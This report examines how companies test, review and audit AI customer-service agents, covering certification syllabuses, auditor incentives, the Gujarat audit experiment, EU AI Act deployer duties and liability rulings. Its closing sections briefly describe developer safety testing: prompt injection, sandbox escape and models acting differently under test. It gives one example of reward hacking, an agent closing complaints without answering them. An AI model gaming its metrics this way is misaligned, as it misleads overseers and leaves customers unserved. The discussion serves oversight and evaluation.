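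The 601 cases are also different cases, each run once, so they measure average success and leave open whether the agent can repeat it.

The syllabus is inconsistent about randomness. It describes many chatbots as running on "locked" models between updates, and it describes locked systems as largely deterministic. A later passage, which is the better guide to agents, explains that AI systems often give different outputs for the same input, so a single test proves little.

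The *Certified Tester Specialist Level Testing with Generative AI (CT-GenAI) Syllabus* (Ahmad, Bazzana and colleagues, 2025) covers the use of AI for testing. Its chapters total about 13.6 hours, including just over six on writing prompts. Candidates learn to use a model to draft test cases, write test scripts and analyse test reports. The syllabus describes agents as tools that automate a tester's work.

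Some of the advice would be wrong for testing an agent. Ahmad and colleagues recommend making a model's output more consistent by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, or by fixing the starting point of its random number generator. This is sensible when the model is helping a tester. But a tester who did the same to the retailer's agent would be testing a more consistent agent than the one customers use, and could miss the one refund in ten that goes wrong.

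The course does teach people to distrust fluent text. Candidates learn to spot invented details and faulty reasoning, and in one exercise they try to get at least two models to make things up. Someone with that habit is more likely to look up the returns policy when an agent tells a customer that returns are accepted for 60 days.

### Internal auditors

ISACA, a professional association for people who audit, secure and govern information technology, launched its Advanced in AI Audit certificate in May 2025. Candidates must already hold its Certified Information Systems Auditor qualification, or work in IT audit or advice and hold one of several others. The others listed in ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one* include the IIA's Certified Internal Auditor, a general internal audit qualification, and accountancy qualifications from several countries. ISACA therefore assumes that candidates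 already know how to plan an audit and gather evidence, and the certificate adds knowledge of AI.

The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* divides it into three domains:

- AI governance and risk (33 percent) covers policies, risk management, privacy and regulation.
- AI operations (46 percent) covers data, development, changes, supervision, testing techniques, threats and incidents.
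- AI auditing tools and techniques (21 percent) covers audit planning, sampling, evidence, data analysis and reports.

Candidates for ISACA's AAIA certification need a score of 450 on a scale from 200 to 800. The score depends on the total number of correct answers across all domains, so a candidate could do badly on testing techniques and still pass. Holders must then complete ten hours of AI training a year, according to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*. ISACA's pages for candidates do not give the number of holders.

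The certificate covers much of the work the retailer's auditors did in their July to September review. ISACA lists 23 supporting tasks, 21 of which begin with "evaluate". Candidates learn to evaluate how a company manages changes to its AI, who and what has access to its systems, and how it oversees vendors. An auditor with this training should notice the three untested vendor updates and the agent's unnecessary permission to change delivery addresses.

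There is less evidence in the outline that auditors learn to measure an agent's errors or rescore a sample of its conversations. Candidates also can't use calculators in the exam, so it probably doesn't test whether they can work out the chance of missing a rare failure. Yet according to research that ISACA itself cites, people who audit AI need to know statistics and mathematics.

ISACA's descriptions of the third domain don't clearly separate auditing AI from using AI in audits. The exam outline refers to both techniques for auditing AI systems and AI tools that make audits more efficient. ISACA's introduction to the certificate describes the domain almost entirely as using AI to plan, carry out and report audits. If the questions follow that description, about a fifth of the exam covers the AI tools auditors use.

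The IIA's recent courses also focus more on using AI than on auditing it. *Internal Audit Upskilling for Critical AI Capabilities*, from July 2026, recommends a course on writing prompts and a certificate in using AI to coordinate assurance work. It also describes training at the insurer MetLife that separates the two skills more clearly. Auditors there attend "Using AI" boot camps, which show them how an AI assistant can speed up common audit tasks. In "Auditing AI" workshops, they take a real use of AI in the company, decide what an audit of it should cover, and practise testing the controls that company policy requires.

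The retailer would do well to copy MetLife's approach, because its auditors could practise on the service agent. But MetLife's workshops cover governance controls, so the retailer would have to add an exercise in which auditors score conversations and compare their scores with an expert's.

Experience using AI probably helps auditors somewhat. Anyone who has watched a model invent a contract clause will be slower to trust an agent's reply about returns. But some habits from using AI do not suit auditing an agent. Gina Adelphia, head of internal audit at the property company Jones Lang LaSalle, told the IIA that auditors should question an AI tool further to see how it reached its conclusions. This may well improve a draft report, but an agent's answers about its own reasoning are poor evidence in an audit, where the auditor needs the log.

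### Reviewers of customer conversations

COPC's standard already requires contact centres to train their reviewers. Calibration and random sampling work for an AI agent's conversations as well as for an employee's, but reviewers who know both methods may still need to learn to read a log of tool calls.

The retailer could teach its reviewers in one morning to check transcripts against logs. It would give each reviewer 20 past conversations with their logs. In some, the log contradicts the transcript. For example, the agent tells the customer it cannot refund a kettle, but the log shows that it has just proposed the refund. At six minutes per conversation, the exercise would take two hours. Afterwards, the reviewers would compare their answers with an expert's, as in any calibration session.

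### Five tasks and three syllabuses

The table compares how the certificates cover five tasks needed to check an agent. "Taught" means candidates must learn to carry out the task. "Mentioned" means the syllabus describes the task, or something close to it, without requiring candidates to do it. "Absent" means no heading in the published outline names the task.

| Task | Testing AI: Dussa-Zieger and colleagues | Testing with AI: Ahmad and colleagues | Auditing AI: ISACA |
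|---|---|---|---|
| Design tests that repeat each case | Mentioned, as part of why one test proves little | Mentioned, as a reason to collect enough data | Absent; nearest topic is testing techniques |
| Read logs of tool calls | Absent | Absent | Absent; nearest topic is evidence collection |
| Estimate rare failure rates | Mentioned, but the exam leaves out the arithmetic | Absent | Absent; nearest topic is sampling |
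| Validate a model judge | Mentioned, with a warning that a second model may share the first one's errors | Mentioned, as a comparison between several models | Absent; nearest topic is supervision of AI |
| Try to make the agent misbehave | Taught, as red teaming | Mentioned, in an exercise that provokes false output | Absent; nearest topic is threats and vulnerabilities |

The comparison is a little unfair to ISACA, because its outline is a list of short headings, while the ISTQB syllabuses run to 93 and 70 pages. ISACA's review manual and courses may well teach some of these tasks. An employer can learn more by asking a certified auditor to estimate a failure rate from a sample with no failures than by reading the outline.

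Testers are closer to being able to validate a judge than the table suggests. Candidates for the certificate in testing AI must calculate accuracy, precision and recall for a model that sorts items into two groups, and a judge that flags faulty conversations is one. In the retailer's example week, the judge's recall (also called sensitivity) was 80 percent, and its precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 18 percent.

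The judge's accuracy was 94.8 percent, meaning that it classified that share of the 20,000 conversations correctly. A judge that never flagged anything would score 98.7 percent, because only 1.3 percent of the conversations are faulty. A tester who has learned all three measures should see why a vendor's claim of "95 percent accuracy" is worth little. But the syllabus does not include specificity, which the retailer needs to correct the flagged rate.

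A short course in the retailer's own business would cover most of what is missing. A tester who understands red teaming and recall could learn in a few days to plan repeated runs and read the agent's logs. Learning when a customer may return a coat bought in a sale takes longer, and no general syllabus can cover it.

### How ready auditors feel

Surveys suggest that most heads of internal audit doubt their teams' ability to audit AI. In *The Biggest AI Audit Risk Is What You Can't See* (2026), the research company Gartner reports that 83 percent of audit leaders called AI governance a priority for 2026, but only 34 percent felt confident in their ability to address it. The article does not say how many people responded.

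In an earlier survey that asked more directly about audits, Optro reports that 28 percent of leaders were confident that their teams could audit AI risks effectively. *Internal Audit Profession Must Embrace AI* (2025), which Optro published under its former name, AuditBoard, puts the sample at 213 internal audit leaders. Even if the sample was random, the true share could be anywhere from 22 to 34 percent, so this result is compatible with Gartner's. The European auditors in Chartered IIA's survey seemed more comfortable, but they were rating whether their coverage was in proportion to each risk, not how well they did the work.

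Confidence is also an imperfect guide to skill. An audit leader who has learned how hard rare failures are to detect may feel less confident than one who has never looked for them.

Other widely quoted figures concern auditors' use of AI in their own work. Gartner (2026) polled 161 heads of internal audit during a webinar in May 2026. Ninety-three percent reported some use of AI, but only 15 percent of audit functions had defined and organised uses for it. In a separate Gartner (2026) webinar poll of 743 audit professionals, 60 percent used generative AI to draft findings, ratings or reports, and 30 percent used it for audit testing. An auditor who has a model match invoices to purchase orders would count towards that 30 percent, so the figure does not measure how many auditors test AI.

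Gartner's 83 percent for AI governance is easy to confuse with another figure cited by the IIA. In a survey by the IIA's research foundation and Optro, 83 percent of internal audit leaders expected to use more AI over the coming year. That figure is about the auditors' own tools, but someone who read the two together could conclude that auditors are preparing to audit AI on a large scale.

*More Internal Audit Teams Are Embracing AI* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a December 2026 report by Optro on internal auditors' growing use of AI and the growing concern that the profession may be falling behind. If that concern is about efficiency, using more AI in the audit department could ease it. But this would do little to tell a board whether the AI service agent pays the right refunds, unless auditors used the time they saved to check the agent.

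### Do certified people find more faults?

These certificates show that someone passed a multiple-choice test of knowledge. ISACA tells candidates that certification brings higher earnings, better chances of being hired and more professional credibility, but it does not list finding more faults as a benefit. Certification may still help people find more faults, but pass marks and salaries are not evidence that it does.

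A company could test whether a course makes its testers or reviewers better at finding faults by choosing at random which half takes it first. Before the other half starts, everyone would score the same conversations, some with faults that the company has planted. Comparing certified with uncertified staff would not settle the question, because ambitious and experienced people are more likely to take the exam.

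Suppose untrained reviewers find 60 percent of the planted faults and training raises this to 75 percent. The company would need about 150 verdicts on faulty conversations from each group, trained and untrained, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Ten people who each see 15 faults would provide that many. In practice it would need more, because reviewers differ in how careful they are, so verdicts from the same person tend to be similar. The retailer probably has too few reviewers for this, but a large contact centre or a training company could collect enough verdicts within weeks. Reviewers should also see conversations without faults, because otherwise a course that only taught people to flag more would appear to work.

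## Budgets, independence and liability

People who check AI agents need a reason to report faults as well as the skill to recognise them, but many can lose more by reporting a fault than by missing one.

| Checker | Who controls their pay or future work | What reporting a fault may cost them | What missing a fault may cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester on the team that builds the agent | The manager who wants to launch it | An argument over the release date | Little, because complaints reach customer service months later |
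| Conversation reviewer paid for volume | The head of customer service | Time, and so a lower score for productivity | Nothing, unless someone scores the same conversation again |
| Internal auditor | The board, and often the finance chief for daily matters | The goodwill of managers the next audit depends on | Reputation, if the fault becomes public |
| Outside assessor | The company under assessment | The client, who can hire another firm next time | Reputation or accreditation, if anyone finds out |

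Suppose a retailer's reviewer needs six minutes to score a conversation with no faults and 15 to score a faulty one, because the reviewer has to find the cause and write it up. In a 30-hour week, a reviewer who notices no faults can score 300 conversations. One who finds 20 faults can score only 270, so a manager who counts conversations will rate the more careful reviewer 10 percent lower. A bonus for each fault would cause the opposite problem, since reviewers could earn it by flagging conversations that were fine. It is safer to base pay on how often reviewers agree with an expert on a few conversations that they can't identify in advance.

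The problem for testers is mostly timing. The launch manager gets credit for the launch in November, but the cost of wrong refunds comes out of someone else's budget in February. The retailer could pay launch bonuses only after three months of live results, so that the manager would have a reason to want faults found early.

### Staff and money for internal audit

Internal auditors have the strongest formal protection of these four groups, but most companies employ few of them. The best recent figures are in the *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit*. The Internal Audit Foundation, the IIA's research arm, surveyed 373 heads of internal audit between 23 October and 2 December 2025, accepting one response from each organisation. Of the responses, 84 percent came from the United States and only about 3 percent came from retailers.

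The average audit function had 16.5 full-time staff, including any hired from outside firms. Cybersecurity took up 9 percent of the average audit plan for the coming year, and other IT took up 8 percent. The last column of the table applies that combined 17 percent to organisations of every size, which is a simplification.

| Employees in the organisation | Average audit staff, all sectors | Average audit staff, financial services | Staff for cybersecurity and IT, all sectors |
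|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 or fewer | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| 5,001 to 10,000 | 17.0 | 51.0 | 2.9 |
| 10,001 to 50,000 | 27.7 | 104.6 | 4.7 |
| More than 50,000 | 72.8 | 320.0 | 12.4 |

If each auditor works 1,600 hours a year, 1.3 auditors have about 2,100 hours for all IT audits, including passwords, backups and payment systems. A 300-hour audit of one service agent would take a seventh of that time. Auditing a dozen agents would take 3,600 hours, more than the team would have even if it gave up all its other technology audits.

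The survey has no separate category for AI, so it doesn't show how much time auditors spend on it. A head of audit could plan a review of the retailer's agent under IT, operations (17 percent of the average plan) or third-party relationships (4 percent).

Audit functions also had less money than a year earlier, except in financial services.

| Change over the past year | All sectors, 2024 survey | All sectors, 2025 survey | Financial services, 2025 survey |
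|---|---|---|---|
| Budget increased | 34% | 23% | 40% |
| Budget cut | 11% | 19% | 9% |
| Staff increased | 25% | 23% | 32% |
| Staff cut | 11% | 18% | 10% |

The share of audit heads who called their funding insufficient rose from 22 to 30 percent, while the share who called it mostly or completely sufficient fell from 53 to 45 percent. Few department heads consider their budgets too large, so the change is more informative than the levels. Chance alone would not usually produce an eight-point rise in samples of this size, but different people may have answered each year.

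Funding also varied with how closely auditors felt their work matched the organisation's strategy. Of those who said it was fully or almost fully aligned, 59 percent had sufficient funding, compared with 29 percent of those who said it was somewhat aligned. This is a correlation, and the same people rated both their alignment and their funding, though IIA president Anthony Pugliese said the research "confirms a direct link". Auditors who examine what matters most to the company may earn larger budgets, which would make it easier to fund an audit of an important agent. Or managers may pay more willingly for auditors who don't question the strategy, which would make it harder to report that an agent central to that strategy is giving wrong answers.

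### Reporting to the finance chief

A head of internal audit usually has two reporting lines. The functional line covers the audit plan and the head's performance review and pay. The administrative line covers daily matters such as expenses and personnel administration. In the survey, 85 percent of heads of audit reported functionally to an audit committee, a board or a similar body. The share was 95 percent in financial services and 67 percent in the public sector.

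Audit heads more often report to a manager on administrative matters. Overall, 38 percent reported to the chief financial officer, but the share was 78 percent at publicly traded companies and 65 percent at privately held ones. (Only 29 privately held companies took part, so their true share could be from about 46 to 82 percent.) In financial services, 21 percent reported to the chief financial officer and 47 percent to the chief executive or president.

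At the retailer, the finance chief may have approved the agent because it would save £400,000 a year in wages. The same person must then approve the £20,000 the auditors want for a specialist who can read the agent's logs. A refusal would weaken the audit even if the finance chief only wanted to save money and had no wish to suppress a finding, because the auditors would examine the approval records instead, which they can do without help.

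The board can correct this if it knows about the problem. Eighty-nine percent of the audit heads had attended every audit committee meeting in the past year, and just over half of the committees met more than four times. An auditor therefore has regular opportunities to tell the committee that the agent's logs went unread for lack of £20,000. The survey did not cover how often auditors do so, or whether managers had ever pressed them to soften a report.

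Audit heads' other duties also threaten their independence. Eighty-six percent of audit heads were responsible for something besides internal audit, including 34 percent who ran enterprise risk management and 27 percent who had compliance duties. Someone else has to audit those areas. Small companies combine these jobs to save money, and they are also the least likely to have a second person qualified to do the audit.

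Regulation probably explains much of the exception for financial services. Bank supervisors have long expected independent audits and, for statistical models, separate validation. But the survey did not cover why budgets differed, and banks could have had a better year.

### The Gujarat experiment

Surveys can show who pays auditors and who supervises them, but not whether auditors would report differently under another arrangement. The best causal evidence comes from a two-year pollution-control experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, and described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

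Industrial plants there had to submit a yearly pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. Plants nevertheless paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors probably reported measurements they had not taken.

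The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new arrangement with four changes:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees for each audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

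Late in the second year, the engineers also took readings at ordinary plants so the researchers could check both groups of auditors against an independent measurement.

| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | Share |
|---|---|
| Plants that chose and paid their own auditor | About 29% |
| Plants under the new arrangement | About 5% |

Auditors at ordinary plants reported that 7 percent of readings for soot and dust from boilers were over the limit, while the engineers found that 59 percent were. The auditors had put most of their readings just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

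Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants they did not depend on for payment. So the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms joining the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator penalised violations. Plants slightly over the limit received a closure warning or lost their electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases, compared with more than 70 percent for plants at over ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore reduced pollution mainly at plants that risked a severe penalty.

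The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. When the accuracy payments began, reported pollution jumped at the plants under the new arrangement, which suggests the payments helped. That comparison is weaker than the main one because it depends on assumptions about how pollution would otherwise have changed.

### How far this applies to AI assurance

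A vendor that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report chooses and pays its assessor, as the plants in Gujarat did, so the conflict of interest is nearly the same. Some of the protections, such as accreditation, also resemble those that failed there. AIUC has a further conflict because it advises vendors, tests their agents and earns commission on insurance.

The size of the effect in Gujarat probably does not carry over to AI assessors. Auditors there competed by selling cheap reports in a market where everyone already distrusted them. Large audit firms have more reputation to lose, and Duflo and colleagues expect a concentrated market to produce more honest audits. They also warn, citing recent American history, that reputation is not enough without oversight. Nobody appears to have measured how often AI assessors pass an agent or a company that should have failed, and the figure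 of 29 percent is not an estimate of that rate.

An AI agent is also harder to recheck than a pollution reading. A second engineer can repeat a pollution measurement ten days later and compare it with the legal limit, but there is no such number for checking an assessor's conclusion that a company's AI governance is adequate. Technical tests are easier to repeat if the vendor keeps the tested version available and the second assessor compares success rates over many runs.

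The largest difference is that in Gujarat the report went to a regulator who could cut off a plant's electricity, while a report on a service agent usually goes to the vendor, which decides who sees it. A retailer can refuse to buy the agent, but one refusal may not worry a vendor with hundreds of customers. Several large buyers could do more by paying into a common fund, having a third party choose the assessor, and requiring a second firm to repeat a fifth of the tests. This need not be expensive, since the entire Gujarat reform cost roughly $1,300 per plant.

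A company can do much of this internally. The retailer could assign conversations to reviewers at random and have an expert rescore 40 of each week's 200 conversations, which would take four hours. Reviewers would know that the expert rechecks some conversations, but not which ones. Part of their bonus could depend on how closely their scores match the expert's.

These changes reward honesty, but they don't help if nobody has designed the right test. The pollution auditors knew how to measure soot and often chose not to. An honest assessor who never asks the agent about returns will still miss that it falsely promises customers 60 days to return a purchase.

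### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

A company has more reason to pay for good checks if it is responsible for the results. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that deploy AI as well as on those that supply it. The main duties for deployers are in Article 26, which applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI used to select job applicants, evaluate employees or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that answers questions about coats and proposes refunds is probably not high-risk, but if the retailer also bought an agent to shortlist applicants for shop jobs, Article 26 would apply to that agent.

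The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the supplier's instructions for use and monitor the system as those instructions direct. They must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. They must keep the system's automatic logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

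The dates changed in July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the first formal amendments to the Act since its adoption in 2024. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, Article 26 applies from these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Start date |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as selecting job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
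| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already in use before the date these rules apply to it is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A retailer that deploys its recruitment agent in November 2027 might avoid Article 26 for years. It would need legal advice on whether switching to a new underlying model counts as a significant change.

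The same law weakened a duty that applies to every deployer, including those that use only an ordinary service agent. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, and a short course could meet this requirement.

Fines for breaching Article 26 can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Standard Intelligence's guide to the article. Those fines are large enough to get a board's attention, but many companies could meet the duties on paper without learning much about the agent, as the recruitment example shows.

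| Duty | A record that could show compliance | A check of whether the arrangement works |
|---|---|---|
| Assign competent people to oversight | A job description and a training certificate | Add applications that the agent wrongly rejected, and count how many the staff rescue |
| Monitor the system | A policy and signed monthly reports | Have an expert judge a random sample of applications again |
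| Keep logs for six months | The storage setting | Reconstruct one decision from five months ago |
| Suspend the system if it presents a risk | A written procedure | Switch it off in a drill and time how long that takes |

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, guidance from an association of privacy professionals, says companies often present an organisational chart as proof of oversight, when they should be able to name the reviewer, the events that trigger intervention and the person who then decides. Many also have a record-keeping policy but can't prove that it covers the AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

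Another weakness of the monitoring rule is that it refers deployers to the supplier's instructions. A supplier that writes sparse instructions makes its customers' duty easier to meet, and also makes it harder to find fault with its own product.

### Who answers for an agent's statements

Ordinary law already applies to some agents that Article 26 doesn't cover. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot suggested that he could apply for a lower bereavement fare after travelling, but employees later told him that he couldn't. He took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal ruled for him and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

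Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity and that the right answer was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments. *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a commentary by the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman, quotes its findings that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" and that there was no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. The false promise of a 60-day return is almost the same case, and a link to the correct policy would not necessarily protect the retailer.

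Lawyers elsewhere use the ruling as a starting point for discussion, even though the tribunal only handles claims of up to C$5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, and other courts don't have to follow it. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) takes up the same question for companies in South Africa.

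The Regional Court of Munich reached a similar result in a larger dispute on 9 June 2026, when it held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results (Heaton, *You can't blame the AI*, 2026). The summaries had linked two publishers to scams, although none of the cited pages did. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Google will challenge the judgment and says most summaries are accurate (TechCentral, *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*, 2026).

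Google both built and ran the system, so the Munich case does not settle how a deployer and its vendor should divide the cost. It does show that claims can come from people who never used the service, like the publishers, as well as from customers who relied on a wrong answer, like Moffatt. If the retailer's agent told a customer that a named supplier sold counterfeit kettles, the supplier might sue. Reviewers who check only policy answers and refunds could miss that statement.

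From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect customers using a chatbot with a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Companies can easily measure this, and the rule would help customers like those waiting in Commonwealth Bank's phone queue. But it doesn't help customers who believe an agent's wrong answer and never ask for a person.

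### Vendor contracts

The retailer may be liable to its customer even if the vendor caused the error, and would then have to recover its loss from the vendor under their contract. Software vendors commonly limit their liability to the fees paid over the past 12 months, exclude indirect losses and decline to guarantee that AI output is accurate. Suppose the retailer pays £120,000 a year and a fault in the vendor's software leaks addresses, which costs the retailer £2 million. Under such a limit, the retailer would bear at least £1.88 million of that.

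Everyday errors usually stay below the limit, but the retailer has to prove whose fault they were. The agent may have promised 60 days because the model invented the figure or because the retailer left an old policy page online. Without the log of what the agent retrieved, neither side can show which happened. A retailer that negotiates only one extra clause should ask for access to those logs, because it will need them to enforce most of the other clauses.

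Pricing can also create a conflict of interest, because some vendors charge for each conversation the agent resolves. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that the returns period is 60 days, the customer leaves satisfied and the vendor earns its fee. The contract could let the company withhold the fee if the customer gets in touch again about the same order within 60 days, or if a reviewer finds the answer wrong.

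Vendors may also face claims. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to continue a discrimination case against Workday, whose software screened applications for many employers. The case could proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' legal agent, but the judge did not decide whether it had discriminated. If such claims succeed, vendors will have a direct reason to test how their products treat people, even if their contracts with deployers limit their liability.

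### Insurance

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) says that insurers, like courts and regulators, are making businesses pay for their chatbots' invented answers. Insurers do this partly by refusing cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses, available from January 2026, that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions.

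General liability insurance mainly covers injury, property damage and certain other claims, such as defamation, so it would rarely have paid for a wrong refund even without the exclusions. The exclusions matter more in a case like the one in Munich, where an agent makes a false statement about somebody's business.

When an insurance policy excludes losses caused by an AI agent, the company that deployed it bears the whole loss, so it has a stronger reason to check the agent. But it also loses an outsider who might have asked to see the results. Insurers that offer cover can demand controls first, as cyber insurers did when they began asking companies to use multi-factor authentication. For an agent, they might require a hard limit on refunds or separate access to each customer's records, because an underwriter can verify those from the settings. Underwriters are less likely to ask how often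 reviewers miss a wrong answer about company policy, since few companies could tell them.

### Better checks or better records

Supporters of liability argue that a company will look for errors if it has to pay for them. The Air Canada ruling fits this view because the tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care over accuracy. Under that test, a company that samples and corrects its agent's answers has a better defence than one that only has a policy.

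The amounts may be too small to have this effect. The retailer's auditors estimate that honouring the agent's false promise of a 60-day return would cost £1,600 a week, for 20 late coats at £80 each. Paying reviewers £25 an hour to read 200 conversations a week costs £500, so finding the error quickly is well worth the money. But if the retailer turns those 20 customers away, perhaps one in 50 will bring a claim. At £280 for each lost claim, including fees and staff time, it would lose an average of £112 a week, which is too little for liability alone to justify the cost of the reviewers.

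In the pollution experiment, too, the plants that cleaned up were mostly those facing severe penalties. Liability is therefore more likely to improve checks for leaked addresses or unfair hiring, where one case can be expensive, than checks for small errors spread over many customers. A regulator or a group action could change that by combining the small claims.

Liability can also make companies reluctant to check their agents. If a report finds faults in 1.3 percent of conversations and nobody acts on it, it can be used as evidence against the company, so a cautious lawyer may prefer that nobody write it. Under the tribunal's reasoning, avoiding checks is a poor strategy because a company with no results would struggle to show reasonable care. A manager who expects few claims may still prefer it.

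The audit survey provides some evidence that legal duties change how auditors spend their time. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies listed in the United States to assess their controls over financial reporting. At organisations that apply it, auditors planned to spend 30 percent of their effort on financial reporting and 11 percent on reviews of operations. At other organisations, the shares were 4 and 22 percent. The two groups differ in other ways, but the law is the obvious explanation for most of the gap in financial reporting. A similar duty for AI would probably lead auditors to examine agents, but it might also leave them less time for operational reviews, which would reveal problems such as customers being unable to get through by phone.

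Article 26 seems more likely to improve records than accuracy, at least at first. It requires logs, named people and monitoring, but it sets no error rate that a deployer must measure or meet. These requirements would still help, because six months of logs would let an auditor reconstruct a decision that many companies can't trace today, and a named reviewer with authority can switch an agent off. Whether anyone uses the logs to look for errors depends on the company's incentives, or on a regulator who asks for the monitoring results as well as the policy.

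The delay gives researchers time to measure the error rates of recruitment agents at European companies before December 2027. They could measure them again a year later and compare the change with the change at similar companies outside Europe. They would have to follow new systems as well as old ones, because many agents already in use will be exempt.

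## How company checks differ from developers' evaluations

The developer can look inside the model that runs the retailer's agent, and examines it at length before any customer uses it. But the developer doesn't know the retailer's returns policy, so it won't discover that the agent accepts coats after 45 days. The retailer can't look inside the model, so it has few ways to find out whether the model behaves differently when a situation looks like a test.

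### What a developer examines before release

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 with a system card, a technical report on how a developer built and tested a model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one model. Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, so anyone can use it, but organisations must apply to use Mythos. The retailer's agent would run on Fable.

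Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the card section by section. Much of the card concerns the harm people could do with the model. In one exercise, experts used it on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but wants to know what result would have changed it.

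Anthropic also tests whether people can misuse the model, for example by getting past its safeguards or using it to run influence campaigns. These tests include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email attachment.

Other tests look for behaviour that nobody asked for. Anthropic gives the model impossible tasks, checks whether it breaks out of a sandbox, and runs an automated audit of how it behaves in many invented situations. Anthropic also reviews what the model did during pilot use. Researchers study the numerical signals inside the model while it works, looking for signs of things that do not appear in its replies.

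In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic uses evidence of this kind to argue that the danger from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is low. Anthropic considers its models unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and thinks it very unlikely that it has missed severe, widespread misalignment. It also thinks its safeguards are likely to limit most kinds of damage. The report is about catastrophes, so it does not cover mistakes such as a wrong £60 refund. Anthropic thinks catastrophes are less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from its own use of them.

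### Different questions, different resources

| | Developer's evaluation | Retailer's checks |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Could this model cause serious harm, or help someone cause it? | Does this agent do its job correctly under our rules? |
| Object tested | The model, mostly with the developer's own tools and settings | The model with the retailer's instructions, tools, permissions and data |
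| Access | The model's internals, its training and its replies | The agent's replies and, if the vendor supplies them, its logs |
| Time | Mostly the weeks before release | Before launch, then every week the agent works |
| Skill | Machine learning researchers, security specialists and biologists | Testers, service staff and auditors who can learn the returns policy |
| Volume | Large automated batches and long expert exercises | A few hundred test cases and a sample of 20,000 live conversations a week |

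If all 32 participants used their full 16 hours, the biology exercise alone took 512 hours of their time. The retailer's reviewers spend 20 hours a week scoring conversations, so they would need about half a year to reach that total.

Computing costs are a smaller obstacle for the retailer. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for Fable 5.2 and $40 per million output tokens. A test conversation with 30,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens would therefore cost 36 cents. Running 200 cases ten times each would cost $720, plus the cost of the simulated customer. Paying someone from the returns department to write the 200 correct outcomes and read the failures would cost more.

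The developer's evaluations also go out of date quickly for a company that always uses the newest model. Anthropic released version 5 on 9 June 2026, version 5.1 on 1 September and version 5.2 on 9 November, 12 and then about 10 weeks apart. An internal audit of one quarter could easily cover two models.

### What each side misses

Most company tests compare an agent's result with the expected one, so they can miss an agent that reaches the right result by cheating. Developers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies a task's checks without doing what the task was for. Suppose the retailer tells its agent to reduce the number of open complaints. The agent could close them without answering, and a manager who looks only at the number of open cases would think it had done the job.

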